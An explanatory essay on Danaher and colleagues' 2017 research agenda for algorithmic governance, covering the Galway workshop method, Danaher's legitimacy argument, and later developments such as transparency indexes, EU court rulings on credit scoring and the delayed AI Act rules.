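# The 2017 research agenda for algorithmic governance by John Danaher and co-authors

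## What is algorithmic governance, and what did the Galway group want to know about it?

*Algorithmic governance* (2017), by John Danaher, Michael Hogan and colleagues, is a research agenda for the study of government by computer. It appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in September 2017 and has fourteen authors, from seven universities and IBM. Danaher taught law at the National University of Ireland in Galway (now the University of Galway), and Hogan worked in its psychology department. In "Algorithmic Governance" (2017), a post on his blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, Danaher called the paper "a bit different from my usual fare" because it reports on a workshop that he and Hogan had run.

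The workshop was part of an event at Galway on 18 March 2016. The event record, University of Galway's *Algorithmic Governance* (2016), gives the full title as "Algorithmic Governance: What is Missing from the Debate?" and lists Danaher and his colleague Rónán Kennedy as programme co-chairs. Speakers gave short papers, and fifteen participants then discussed a single question: what are the barriers to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance? The Irish Research Council and the Whitaker Institute, a research institute at NUI Galway, funded the event, including travel and accommodation. The day before the event, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Algocracy and Transhumanism* (2016), Danaher had announced a grant from the same council for his own project, whose topics included the new forms of government that technology makes possible.

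### How a tax office might use an algorithm

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer algorithms to steer people's behaviour or to make or shape decisions about them, here mainly in public life. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions that turns an input into an output. For example, a tax authority that receives far more returns than its inspectors can read might use a program to score each return for the likelihood of evasion. The inspectors then audit the highest-scoring returns first.

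Legal scholars usually divide such a system into four stages, and Danaher and colleagues adopt the division:

- Collection: the authority gathers tax returns, employers' reports and financial records.
- Processing: the program searches the data for patterns that suggest evasion.
- Use: inspectors open audits, or the system sends out letters by itself.
- Feedback: the results of the audits go back into the system and change the next round of scores.

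The last stage turns the sequence into a loop, but it also lets mistakes persist. If inspectors audit only the people the program picks, the office learns very little about the evaders the program missed.

Ethicists and lawyers who study these loops mostly want to know what role humans play in them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher describes three versions of the tax case. With a human *in* the loop, the software selects audit targets only when an official asks for them. With a human *on* the loop, the software runs constantly and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials choose whether to follow them. With humans *out of* the loop, the machines do everything. The terms come from the debate about military drones, where a weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself unless somebody overrides it. Danaher's tax officials have more control than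 the label suggests, because nothing the software recommends happens unless they carry it out.

How the program got its rules matters as much as who supervises it. An official could write the selection rule by hand, such as flagging every return that claims more than a third of income as expenses, and anybody who reads that rule can dispute it. Or programmers could use a learning procedure that derives its own weighting of hundreds of factors from a large file of past audits. Danaher and colleagues call hand-written systems "top-down" and machine-learning systems "bottom-up", and they give the shift towards machine learning, with its effect on transparency, as part of their reason for holding the workshop. If nobody can explain a system's reasons in ordinary language, an inspector in the loop can still approve or reject its choices but has little basis for second-guessing them, so the inspector's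 signature on an audit letter is weaker evidence of human oversight than it seems.

The group did not regard any of this as wholly new. Max Weber and later sociologists had described the modern state as a kind of machine, with subdivided tasks and specialised roles, and the cyberneticians of the early computer age wanted to automate parts of it. Danaher and colleagues thought the current systems differ from those forerunners in degree, because they are faster and larger and reach further into daily life.

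### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Much of the thinking behind the workshop comes from Danaher's 2016 article. He had tried it out in November 2015 at a seminar of the Programmable City project in Maynooth, according to the notice for his talk *The Threat of Algocracy* (2015). He took the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh. In Aneesh's scheme, prices structure what people do in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. The forms overlap, and an ordinary government department can contain an algocratic system. Danaher intends the word neutrally and is not writing about machines that seize power.

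He separates two worries that people tend to run together. What he calls the hiddenness concern is about data: organisations collect and use it covertly, without the consent of the people it describes. This is a matter of privacy, and by 2014 it had already produced a ruling of the European Court of Justice, which struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years. The opacity concern is about reasons: the system may work in ways that human beings cannot follow. A tax office could publish every one of its data sources and get every taxpayer's consent, and still nobody might be able to explain why the program picked one return and left its neighbour alone. Danaher thought opacity had received too little attention, and he built his argument on it:

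1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow human beings to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of decision procedures.

Legitimacy here is the property that gives a coercive public process the right to exercise authority over people. Some philosophers think it depends on good outcomes, and others on the qualities of the procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. He points out that if only outcomes counted, a court might justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. A purely procedural standard would accept a respectful process that reliably led to bad decisions.

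Danaher models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes help to make decisions legitimate, and some group knows better than everyone else how to reach them, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund resists that conclusion because a procedure must be justifiable to people by reasons they can grasp. In Danaher's version, algorithms take the place of the knowledgeable elite. A government may have good reason to adopt a system that is quicker and more accurate than its staff, but may end up with decisions that no citizen can examine.

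Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. Workers know what the arrangement is for, but they could not find anything without the software, which plots their routes. Danaher fears the same development in public decisions, and he gives three reasons why better design will not easily prevent it. First, trade or government secrecy protects many systems from scrutiny. Second, machine-learning systems often cannot produce explanations for their outputs, and making them easier to interpret seems to involve trade-offs. Third, each new algorithm is added to a tangle of older ones written by many teams, so even an expert would need a very long time to analyze the whole system.

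Danaher argues that people subject to coercion must be able to scrutinise the factors that the system relies on, although they do not need an extremely fine-grained account. Knowing only that the tax program looks for likely evaders is therefore not enough. His standard does not settle how much detail people need, and much of the argument depends on that. For example, it is unclear whether an authority that published its twenty main selection factors but not their weights would pass his test. Danaher grants that citizens already defer to experts on many matters, but he sees this as a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and he expects data-mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

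### Why he does not recommend resistance

The writer Evgeny Morozov had urged people to politicise the problem and sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this would work, since the technology is everywhere and people depend on it. But his main objection is moral, because dismantling the systems would mean giving up the benefits they bring.

Danaher returns to the example of tax evasion, which deprives public services of money. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and individual officials often miss connections between separate pools of financial data, which an algorithm can search continuously. He adds that statistical prediction has already outperformed human experts in certain fields. Automation may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had argued that human officials have implicit biases against minorities, and that automation could protect minorities by leaving less to discretion.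 Danaher stops short of endorsing this, because designers can build their own biases into the code, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the bias.

Danaher weighs lost participation and understanding against better outcomes and possibly fairer treatment, and looks for ways to keep humans involved without giving up the systems. The obvious option is human review, but it fails when nobody can interpret the system and gives power to a few experts when only they can. He also considers improving human cognition by biomedical means, using surveillance technology to monitor the authorities, and giving each citizen a personal algorithmic assistant. He finds none of these satisfactory alone and hesitantly prefers legally required review combined with some kind of enhancement, though he admits the enhancement may not arrive in time.

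The first premise of his argument is about values, while the second is an empirical claim that depends on how officials use these systems, how much affected people understand about them and whether anyone can make them clearer. Philosophy will not settle those empirical matters, so a philosopher of law has good reason to invite a psychologist, some programmers and a former elected official to a workshop.

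### Legitimacy and effectiveness

For that workshop the organisers needed terms that people from different disciplines could share, and they chose a pair. A system is *effective* if it achieves its policy goal. It is *legitimate*, in the paper's short definition, if it remains procedurally fair, open and unbiased. Danaher and colleagues give three grounds for the choice: the two words are broad enough to cover many concerns, they resemble concepts already in use in the literature, and mainstream liberal-democratic theory broadly accepts them. (The organisers also worried that the pair might narrow the inquiry.)

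This pairing differs from the scheme in Danaher's 2016 article, which treated good outcomes as one ingredient of legitimacy. The 2017 paper gives them their own heading, which makes it easier to describe an audit program that catches evaders but treats taxpayers unfairly, or one that is fair but catches nobody. The Galway definition of legitimacy as "fair, open and unbiased" leaves out why the people who control a system are entitled to make its decisions at all. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a paper on automated decision systems, treats legitimacy as that question and argues that theorists often confuse it with fairness, accuracy or efficiency. The Galway definition is open to this criticism, because a fair and unbiased audit program run by a body with no authority to levy tax would still lack legitimacy in the sense of Danaher's own article.

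### What Zarsky and Kitchin had already done

The group started from two existing frameworks. The first was a classification of objections to algorithmic decisions that Zarsky published in 2016. Danaher summarised it in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and drew the diagram of it that the Galway paper prints, with Zarsky's approval. Zarsky's running example is credit scoring, in which a secret formula can decide whether a person gets a loan. He argues that such decisions are distinctive because they can be automatic and they can be opaque. He divides the objections to them into those about efficiency and those about fairness.

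The efficiency objection is that the system gets things wrong, because its data are defective or because human behaviour is hard to predict. Zarsky finds this fairly weak, because errors may cancel out across many sources of data, and because the algorithm should be compared with the bank clerk it replaced, who may have been worse. One fairness objection is that a system may move wealth unfairly, from customers to firms, from ordinary customers to rich ones who can afford to game it, or away from groups that the law protects. Another is that it may treat two seemingly identical people differently for no discoverable reason, even if it is accurate overall. A third is that it may fail to respect people's autonomy, by using their data without consent or by being too complex for them to take part in. Zarsky considers the autonomy objection the hardest to answer, which puts him close to Danaher.

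The other framework, from Kitchin's (2016) *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, is about methods for finding out what algorithms do. (The article appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2017, the date the Galway paper gives.) Danaher and colleagues describe its focus as the translation of policy into code. Kitchin writes more broadly that programmers translate a task or problem into a structured set of rules, and then translate those rules into source code.

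An Irish example in Kitchin's 2014 working paper, an earlier version of the article, shows why the translation is not merely technical. After the 2008 crash, Ireland had many unfinished or empty housing developments, known as ghost estates. To count them from a property database, someone first had to define the term. The paper's definition is an estate of ten or more houses, with over 50% of them vacant or under construction. If the programmers had chosen 20%, the same database could have made the national problem look much larger.

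Kitchin names three challenges for research. Access is difficult, because companies and state agencies keep their code private. Algorithms are also embedded in larger systems, which many people build and possibly no one fully understands. And they keep changing: a firm such as Google or Facebook may run dozens of versions at once, so that a study of one version is only a snapshot. He then appraises six approaches:

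- Reading the code. This can reveal the rules directly, but the code is often a tangle, and few social scientists have both the programming skill and the knowledge of the field to unpick it.
- Writing an algorithm oneself and recording the choices along the way. The record is subjective, and the result is seldom a system that affects people's lives.
- Reverse engineering: feeding in dummy data and comparing the outputs. It works on secret systems, but gives only a blurred picture of them.
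- Interviewing designers, or joining a coding team. One researcher followed a company's project for three years. Such studies explain how software gets made better than they explain the particular algorithms.
- Studying everything around the code, from procurement tenders and laws to finance and institutions. This is a large job, best suited to a team.
- Observing what happens when people use the system. Effects vary with the setting, so one case will not stand for all.

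Kitchin recommends that researchers combine these methods. In the tax office example, dummy returns might show which claims raise the score, while interviews might show why the authority wanted those claims flagged.

Danaher and colleagues had two criticisms of this earlier work. The first was that each framework came from a single scholar, however well informed, and so lacked the range of a group from several disciplines. This carries limited weight, since Zarsky and Kitchin were both drawing together what many others had written. The second, more substantial criticism was that neither framework connected problems to research methods. Zarsky mapped the problems but did not attach a research programme to them, and Kitchin described ways to do research without tying them to a full map of the problems. Someone worried about arbitrary audits could find that problem in Zarsky and some methods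 in Kitchin, but would have to work out which methods suited it. The Galway group wanted to make this connection by listing barriers, with research questions under each one and proposed studies beside the questions.

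## How did fifteen people produce the agenda, and how far can the result be trusted?

The organisers built their list using interactive management, a family of group methods that the American systems scientist John Warfield introduced in the 1970s for complex problems. Participants supply the ideas, and trained facilitators decide how the group will generate, clarify and arrange them. Razzante et al. (2023), in *Interactive Management Research*, describe it as a qualitative method that draws on the expertise and experience of diverse stakeholders. They add that recent versions are called "collective intelligence", the phrase in the Galway paper's subtitle. Earlier groups had used it to plan a city's budget cuts, draw up a national agenda for paediatric nursing and improve how the US Department of Defense buys equipment. As far as Danaher and colleagues knew, nobody had applied it to algorithmic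 governance before.

### Who took part

Danaher and Kennedy chose the participants for their research interests and expertise, and tried to get a spread of disciplines and a reasonable balance of men and women. They invited 20 people and 15 took part. Ten were men and five were women, which just met the organisers' minimum of one-third women. Two of the 15 had volunteered after the organisers advertised the event at their own university and to colleagues of the invitees.

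Fourteen participants worked in universities and one in industry. Their fields included law, computer science, philosophy, geography, psychology and library science. Three had a background in programming and had worked in industry, several had some civil service experience, and one was a former elected official.

In the accepted manuscript, Danaher and colleagues mention that the two men who picked the participants also took part, but the published version omits this. Their participation matters a little because Danaher had already argued that opacity was the neglected problem, and opacity is the first barrier in the agenda. Many other scholars were worried about opacity too, but the list does not independently confirm his view.

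### From emails to a table

The work went through four steps:

1. Before the meeting, the facilitators emailed everyone the workshop's question about barriers, with a short context statement. Each participant, working alone, sent back five answers. This is a version of the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas before the group pools them.
2. Three coders sorted the resulting 57 ideas into categories, also before the meeting. They compared the ideas in pairs to see which were related, and named each group after they had formed it.
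3. At the workshop, participants spent the first hour clarifying what the ideas on the walls meant. Then came two hours of ideawriting: they wrote proposals for research on sheets of paper, exchanged the sheets in silence, added to what they read, and finally discussed the whole set.
4. Afterwards the team transcribed the sheets and condensed them into the published table.

The transparency index illustrates these steps. The coders placed statements about hard-to-understand systems under the heading "opacity of algorithms". To address that barrier, one participant suggested an index of algorithmic transparency, modelled on the political indexes of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. In the published table, this suggestion became a question about whether anyone can measure the transparency of algorithms, and a proposed study to develop an index in consultation with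 organisations that measure political transparency.

The table does not show that the idea came from one person, so the idea appears equal to proposals from several people. The table also does not specify whether the index would score the publication of code or the quality of the explanations people receive.

### What the proposed methods can establish

Danaher and colleagues also counted the research methods that participants proposed. Case studies came up 33 times, surveys 31 and interviews 29, together 53% of the 175 mentions. Action research, in which researchers work with the people they study to change something, came up 13 times, experiments eight and ethnography six. Danaher and colleagues do not say exactly what they counted. Case studies appear only about fifteen times in the published table, so the figures probably come from the original sheets.

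This mix suits questions about what people know and believe. A survey can estimate how many politicians understand the systems their departments buy, and interviews can show why programmers ignore a legal rule. A case study can follow one system from the procurement tender to the first complaint, which is often the only way to learn how a particular decision was made.

It is much weaker on effects. If tax inspectors say in interviews that they nearly always follow the program's recommendations, that does not show that the program changed whom they audit, because they might have picked the same people without it. A researcher would need to compare similar offices with and without the program, ideally after assigning it at random. Several of the agenda's questions are also about cause and effect, including how algorithms affect communities, what causes pessimism about technology, and whether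 computer systems make bureaucracies more complex. The agenda proposes some comparative and long-term studies, which would help, but it mentions experiments only eight times and an intervention once, which is little for so many causal questions.

### Weak points in the procedure

Fifteen people giving five answers each would have produced 75 ideas, but there were 57, and the paper does not explain why. Some participants may have sent fewer than five, or the facilitators may have merged duplicates. Merging would have discarded useful information, because the number of people who independently named a barrier roughly indicates how important the group thought it was.

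A bigger problem is that the Galway coders formed the categories before participants explained what their ideas meant. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which participants write ideas silently, read them out in turn, clarify them and then vote. Similar ideas are grouped only during clarification, and only if everyone agrees. At Galway, the hour for clarification allowed about a minute per idea, and the 2017 paper does not report whether any idea changed category afterwards. The three coders also worked together. If they had sorted the ideas separately, the team could have reported how often they agreed, which would help readers judge whether other coders would have arrived at the same 12 categories.

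The paper reports no vote or ranking. Danaher and colleagues often write that "participants felt" something, and the reader cannot tell whether that means two people or all fifteen. The list includes both excessive optimism and excessive pessimism about technology, possibly because they came from participants who disagreed. This matters little if the agenda is used as a collection of ideas to choose from, but the agenda cannot show what experts agree on or what they would fund first. Liang, Xiong and Preston (2025), in *Methodological reflections to support good practice in using nominal group techniques*, looked at 16 palliative care studies and found that many did not make clear what they counted as consensus. They say this can make such studies less reliable.

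The agenda also does not show which barriers cause others. Interactive management has a technique for this, interpretive structural modelling, in which participants judge whether one item in a pair influences the other, and their answers are used to map the influences. The Galway group did not use it, which matters because the right remedy can depend on which barrier causes the other. Officials may buy opaque systems because they lack the competence to ask for better ones, in which case training would help. Or they may lack competence because suppliers keep the systems secret, which calls for disclosure rules.

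### What research on group methods suggests

Good evidence supports the decision to have people write instead of talk. In a conversation only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas or keep quiet for fear of criticism. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018) report in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* that groups of four who brainstorm aloud produce only about half as many ideas as four people working alone. Exchanging ideas in writing avoids much of this loss, and in some studies groups who wrote did better than the same number of people working alone. The evidence includes a 2000 study, described in *The Psychologist*, in which students used the technique to invent new uses for a paper clip.

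Producing a research programme is very different from a task involving paper clips, though. Such experiments mostly count ideas or rate their novelty, and a longer list of research questions is not necessarily better. Paulus and colleagues knew of no studies on how large a writing group should be, and suspected that members of bigger groups would spend too much time reading. McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven people for nominal groups, although researchers have used up to fourteen, which is still one fewer than the Galway group had.

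The workshop may also have stopped too early. Paulus and colleagues recommend working alone after the group exchange, when people can follow up on what they have just read, but the Galway paper doesn't mention any such period. One company study weakly supports this recommendation: employees who worked in a group first and then alone produced 37% more ideas than those who did the reverse, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *There’s a Better Way to Brainstorm*.

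An alternative was the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies in which Delphi was more accurate and reliable than nominal groups. Forecasting accuracy is not relevant to a research agenda. But most of the people who declined the Galway invitation said they could not take the time out, and a Delphi panel could have included them by email.

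Condensing the sheets into a table also lost some of their meaning. Liang and colleagues found this with their own meeting in Taiwan, where the top recommendation was that staff should recognise the signs of dying. The written version left out the participants' reason, which was to alert the family in time to be there. Something similar happened at Galway. In the body of the paper, participants propose to investigate harms from algorithmic governance, such as defamation and damage to credit. The table describes these as harms "resulting from techno-pessimism", which makes little sense. Liang and colleagues advise researchers to show participants the final list. Many of the Galway participants probably saw it, since the paper has fourteen authors, but the error was still published.

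### Objections and the authors' replies

Danaher and colleagues raise several objections to their own work, some prompted by reviewers. They concede that algorithmic systems may harm minorities most and that they did not select anyone to represent these groups. They reply that they wanted an agenda academics could use, so academics were a suitable group to ask. That is a reasonable defence of the choice of research methods but a weaker one of the list of barriers, because someone whose benefits a program has wrongly stopped may know of obstacles that academics have not encountered. The agenda proposes interviews with affected communities, but researchers will already have chosen the questions by then.

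Several reviewers complained that radical criticism was missing. The authors reply that some of the original statements were openly radical, especially those on techno-utopianism, inequality and private interests, and that all of them hung on the walls during the session. Readers cannot fully check this because the paper prints only a sample of the statements, and the rest are on file with the authors. The authors also point to the short papers that speakers gave before the workshop, about half of which appeared in a special issue of the magazine *Computers and Law*. When the issue came out, Danaher particularly recommended the contributors who shared neither his views nor his analytical approach (*Computers and Law Special Edition on Algorithmic Governance*, 2016).

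Their named example is *Algorithmic Governmentality* (2016), a paper by John Morison, professor of jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast and one of the fourteen authors. The Society for Computers and Law published it. "Governmentality" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for how governments make people knowable and governable. Morison grants that big data can do good. He describes an American initiative in which 67 city, county and state governments agreed to combine health and police data to steer mentally ill people who commit minor offences towards treatment instead of jail. He says trials suggested the jail population could fall by up to 40% with no rise in reported crime.

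Morison worries about democracy. A government that knows in detail what people do every day may conclude that it need not ask them what they want, through consultation or elections. The data seem to include everyone, so the result looks like the will of everyone. But the system works with patterns across fragments of personal data, and what any individual says or how they vote no longer seems to matter. Morison thinks this could do away with politics and with the idea of the citizen that liberal states depend on.

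This objection would apply even to a system that fully met the Galway definition by being effective, fair, open and unbiased. Morison's paper therefore shows that a radical view was present at the event, but the published agenda contains little of it. In the body of the agenda paper, participants call for a study of political language that covers agency, "depoliticisation" and hegemony, which comes close to Morison's concern. The table shortens this to a linguistic analysis of how people discuss big data. Critical scholars can still take up such questions, as Danaher and colleagues argue, but the agenda gives them no particular reason to.

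Danaher and his co-authors accept that their focus on legitimacy and effectiveness leaned towards mainstream liberal thinking, and say they encouraged participants to challenge it. The wording of the question probably made that difficult. Anyone asked to name barriers to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance has to treat it as worth achieving, so a participant who thought the state should not automate certain decisions at all had no obvious way to say so. Pessimism about technology even appears as a barrier, though the agenda asks when such pessimism is justified.

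One reviewer found it ironic that the group had studied algorithms with a method that resembles an algorithm. Danaher and his co-authors reply that their procedure was algorithmic only in the broad sense of following rules, while the agenda is about computerised systems. The distinction is sound. They also acknowledge that the parallel would make an interesting research question.

### Is it the most comprehensive map?

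Danaher and colleagues claim to have produced the "most comprehensive mapping" of the research agenda up to that time. They compare their 12 barriers, 48 questions and 65 proposed studies with Kitchin's single focus, three challenges and six approaches. They also compare the group's work with Zarsky's, and say the group connected problems of efficiency and fairness to problems in education, recruitment, public understanding and institutional complexity.

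The claim holds for the range of topics. Zarsky was classifying objections to automated decisions and had no reason to discuss civil service hiring. The totals are less persuasive because some items overlap. The section on individual rights includes a question about how bias can become embedded in algorithmic governance, and the section on ethical awareness includes one about how such systems create biases. Conflict between public and private interests has its own heading and also appears under privacy.

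The agenda also omits reverse engineering with dummy data, one of Kitchin's six approaches and an obvious choice when an agency keeps its code secret. Kitchin explained the weaknesses of each approach, whereas the Galway table lists proposed studies without any account of what could go wrong with them. A doctoral student would find more topics in the Galway table but would still need Kitchin to plan the study.

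### How others have used it

Other scholars have cited the paper often. The university's page for it lists 244 citations in the Scopus database, without a date. The total doesn't show how many of the citing authors carried out the proposed research and how many just needed a reference for the topic.

Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, belong to the second group. The two political scientists examine how algorithms change the way authorities and companies deal with speeding, disinformation and the sharing economy, and conclude that algorithms increase efficiency but leave the people in charge less discretion. They cite the Galway paper as an overview of the literature, to support a general description of algorithmic governance, and on the characteristics of big data. All the material they cite is in the Galway paper's introductory review, which Danaher and his co-authors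 could have written without holding a workshop.

Some of the authors promoted the agenda. In March 2018 Kennedy gave an invited talk on it at *The Digital Transformation* (2018), a conference at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy. The following year Anthony Behan, the co-author from IBM, recommended the paper to the Humane Algorithm project. Behan (2019) added that many of the ideas in the paper and the project went back to Max Weber's analysis of power.

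Danaher and colleagues invited others to repeat the exercise with different groups and compare the results. Repeating it with the same question but other academics and coders would show how far the 12 categories depended on the particular people involved. Repeating it with benefit claimants or taxpayers whom a program had wrongly flagged would test whether the academics had overlooked barriers well known to the people affected.

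## What does the agenda ask about systems, rights and the law, and what is now known?

Six of the agenda's 12 barriers, with 22 of its 48 questions, concern algorithmic systems, the law around them and the rights of the people they affect. In the table, the number after each barrier shows how many questions it has, and the last column gives the most distinctive study that Danaher and colleagues list for it.

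| Barrier | Worry | Main question | Proposed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity of algorithms (6) | Some systems are hard to understand by nature and others because their owners hide them, and neither the public nor government knows enough to cope | Can anyone measure the transparency of algorithms? | A transparency index modelled on political ones |
| Technological uncertainty (3) | Nobody foresees well how a new system will develop, and the public and policy-makers may take little interest | What can past unintended consequences teach? | Request every document on one finished system and trace how it changed between development and use |
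| Capacity of lawyers and legal systems (3) | Lawyers lack training and legal codes adapt slowly, so people may be unable to challenge bad outcomes | Are regulatory gaps opening up? | Mock trials of problems that may be about to arise |
| Institutional and legal complexity (3) | Bureaucracies are complicated, computers may make them more so, and laws may add to the secrecy | Do laws contribute to a lack of transparency? | Compare how people in a regulatory system think its computers work with how they do work |
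| Commercial against public interests (4) | Companies may refuse to slow down to get a system right, because delay costs them sales | Can governments balance commercial interests and individual rights? | Compare government policy documents with vendors' brochures and websites |
| Effective governance against individual rights (3) | Governments may pursue efficiency at the expense of fair treatment | How does bias become embedded in a system? | Pilot blockchain, a shared digital ledger, as an alternative way of governing |

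The proposals vary in quality. Mock trials are inexpensive and can reveal a gap in the law before it harms anyone. The blockchain pilot is meant to increase transparency and participation, but it would not show how bias gets into a system. To study opacity, the group also suggested watching programmers work over live video. This might teach a researcher something about coding, but programmers who stream their work in public are unlikely to be writing confidential software, such as the software a tax authority uses.

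There is now fairly substantial evidence on three of the agenda's main questions: whether transparency can be measured, whether the law adds to opacity or leaves gaps, and how bias enters a system.

### Measuring transparency

The Galway participant wanted an index for systems of government, but the best-known index of this kind grades companies. Since October 2023 a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton has scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that other organisations use to build products. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team looks at 100 aspects of how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of an indicator for whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

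In 2023 the team scored ten companies for transparency, and the average was 37 out of 100. A follow-up six months later covered 14 companies, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average of 40, with companies most secretive about their training data and computing power.

The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had changed the indicators and made several stricter. It had also added four companies it had never scored, including DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, but the stricter indicators could account for part of that drop. Separating their effect from a real decline in disclosure would require scoring the 2024 disclosures again under the 2025 rules. Comparing companies within a single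 year gives a firmer finding. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

Governments can compel disclosure from their own departments. In November 2021 the UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use this template to describe a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions, and the completed records appear on a public website. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2020 exams controversy as one reason such a standard is needed. That year an algorithm estimated grades for pupils who had not sat exams because of Covid, and it unfairly favoured those at private schools.

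Few bodies used the template while it was voluntary. The government announced in February 2024 that it would make records compulsory. In May 2025 Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, which leaves about six from the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies. The requirement seems to have worked, at least in increasing the number of records.

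The total does not show how many tools are missing. A minister explained in February 2026 that the duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government met its target of publishing a record for every such tool by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded the departments' attached public bodies. Security concerns also limit what records can disclose, since a detailed record of a fraud-detection tool could help people evade it.

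A larger difficulty is that a record describes a tool but does not explain individual decisions. If a program flagged someone's benefit claim, she could look up the record and learn what the program is for and roughly how it works, but not why it flagged her claim. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials analysed published records in March 2026 to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. Reading the records can show whether they are clear, but testing whether they change what people understand requires a survey or, preferably, an experiment in which only some people see the record.

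The answer to the agenda's question is therefore a qualified yes. Researchers can measure how much an organisation discloses, and have done so in three editions of the index. But neither the index nor the register measures whether affected people can follow the reasons for a decision, which was Danaher's original concern about opacity. European courts have come closer to addressing that problem.

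### Credit scores at the EU's highest court

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April 2016, the month after the Galway workshop. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

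These rules appeared to leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks estimates of how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman identified in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA for information about her score and asked it to erase the score. In October 2018 she complained to the regional data protection authority, which rejected her complaint. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the actual decisions. If so, SCHUFA did not owe her an explanation. The bank might have owed her one, but could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

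In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected that reading because it would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, which met that test. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

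How far the ruling reaches depends on the words "draws strongly", for which it sets no threshold. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but one that overrides the score in a quarter of cases might not. The reasoning could also cover a public authority that buys risk scores from a contractor and nearly always follows them, even if an official signs each decision.

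In the other case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It refused to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing further.

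CK went back to court, where an expert said she would need the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), confirming that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. For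 example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

This gives a legal answer to the question of how much detail people need, which Danaher's standard left open. An explanation of that kind helps a customer who wants to know what to change, but it is less useful to one who suspects that it is false, as CK had reason to, because she cannot check it against the formula.

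The case also concerned trade secrets, and it shows that laws can contribute to opacity, which was one of the agenda's questions. An Austrian statute generally denied people a right of access if it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This is one way governments can balance commercial interests and individual rights, another of the agenda's questions, but it works case by case and requires someone willing to litigate. OQ waited more than five years for her ruling, and CK waited more than five years for hers after winning in Austria. Both cases then returned to the national courts.

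### The delayed rules on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by putting duties on those who build and use a system before it hurts anyone. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover uses it classes as "high-risk", such as sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the broader high-risk fields, which include essential services, law enforcement and border management. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, look for biases and correct them.

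Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

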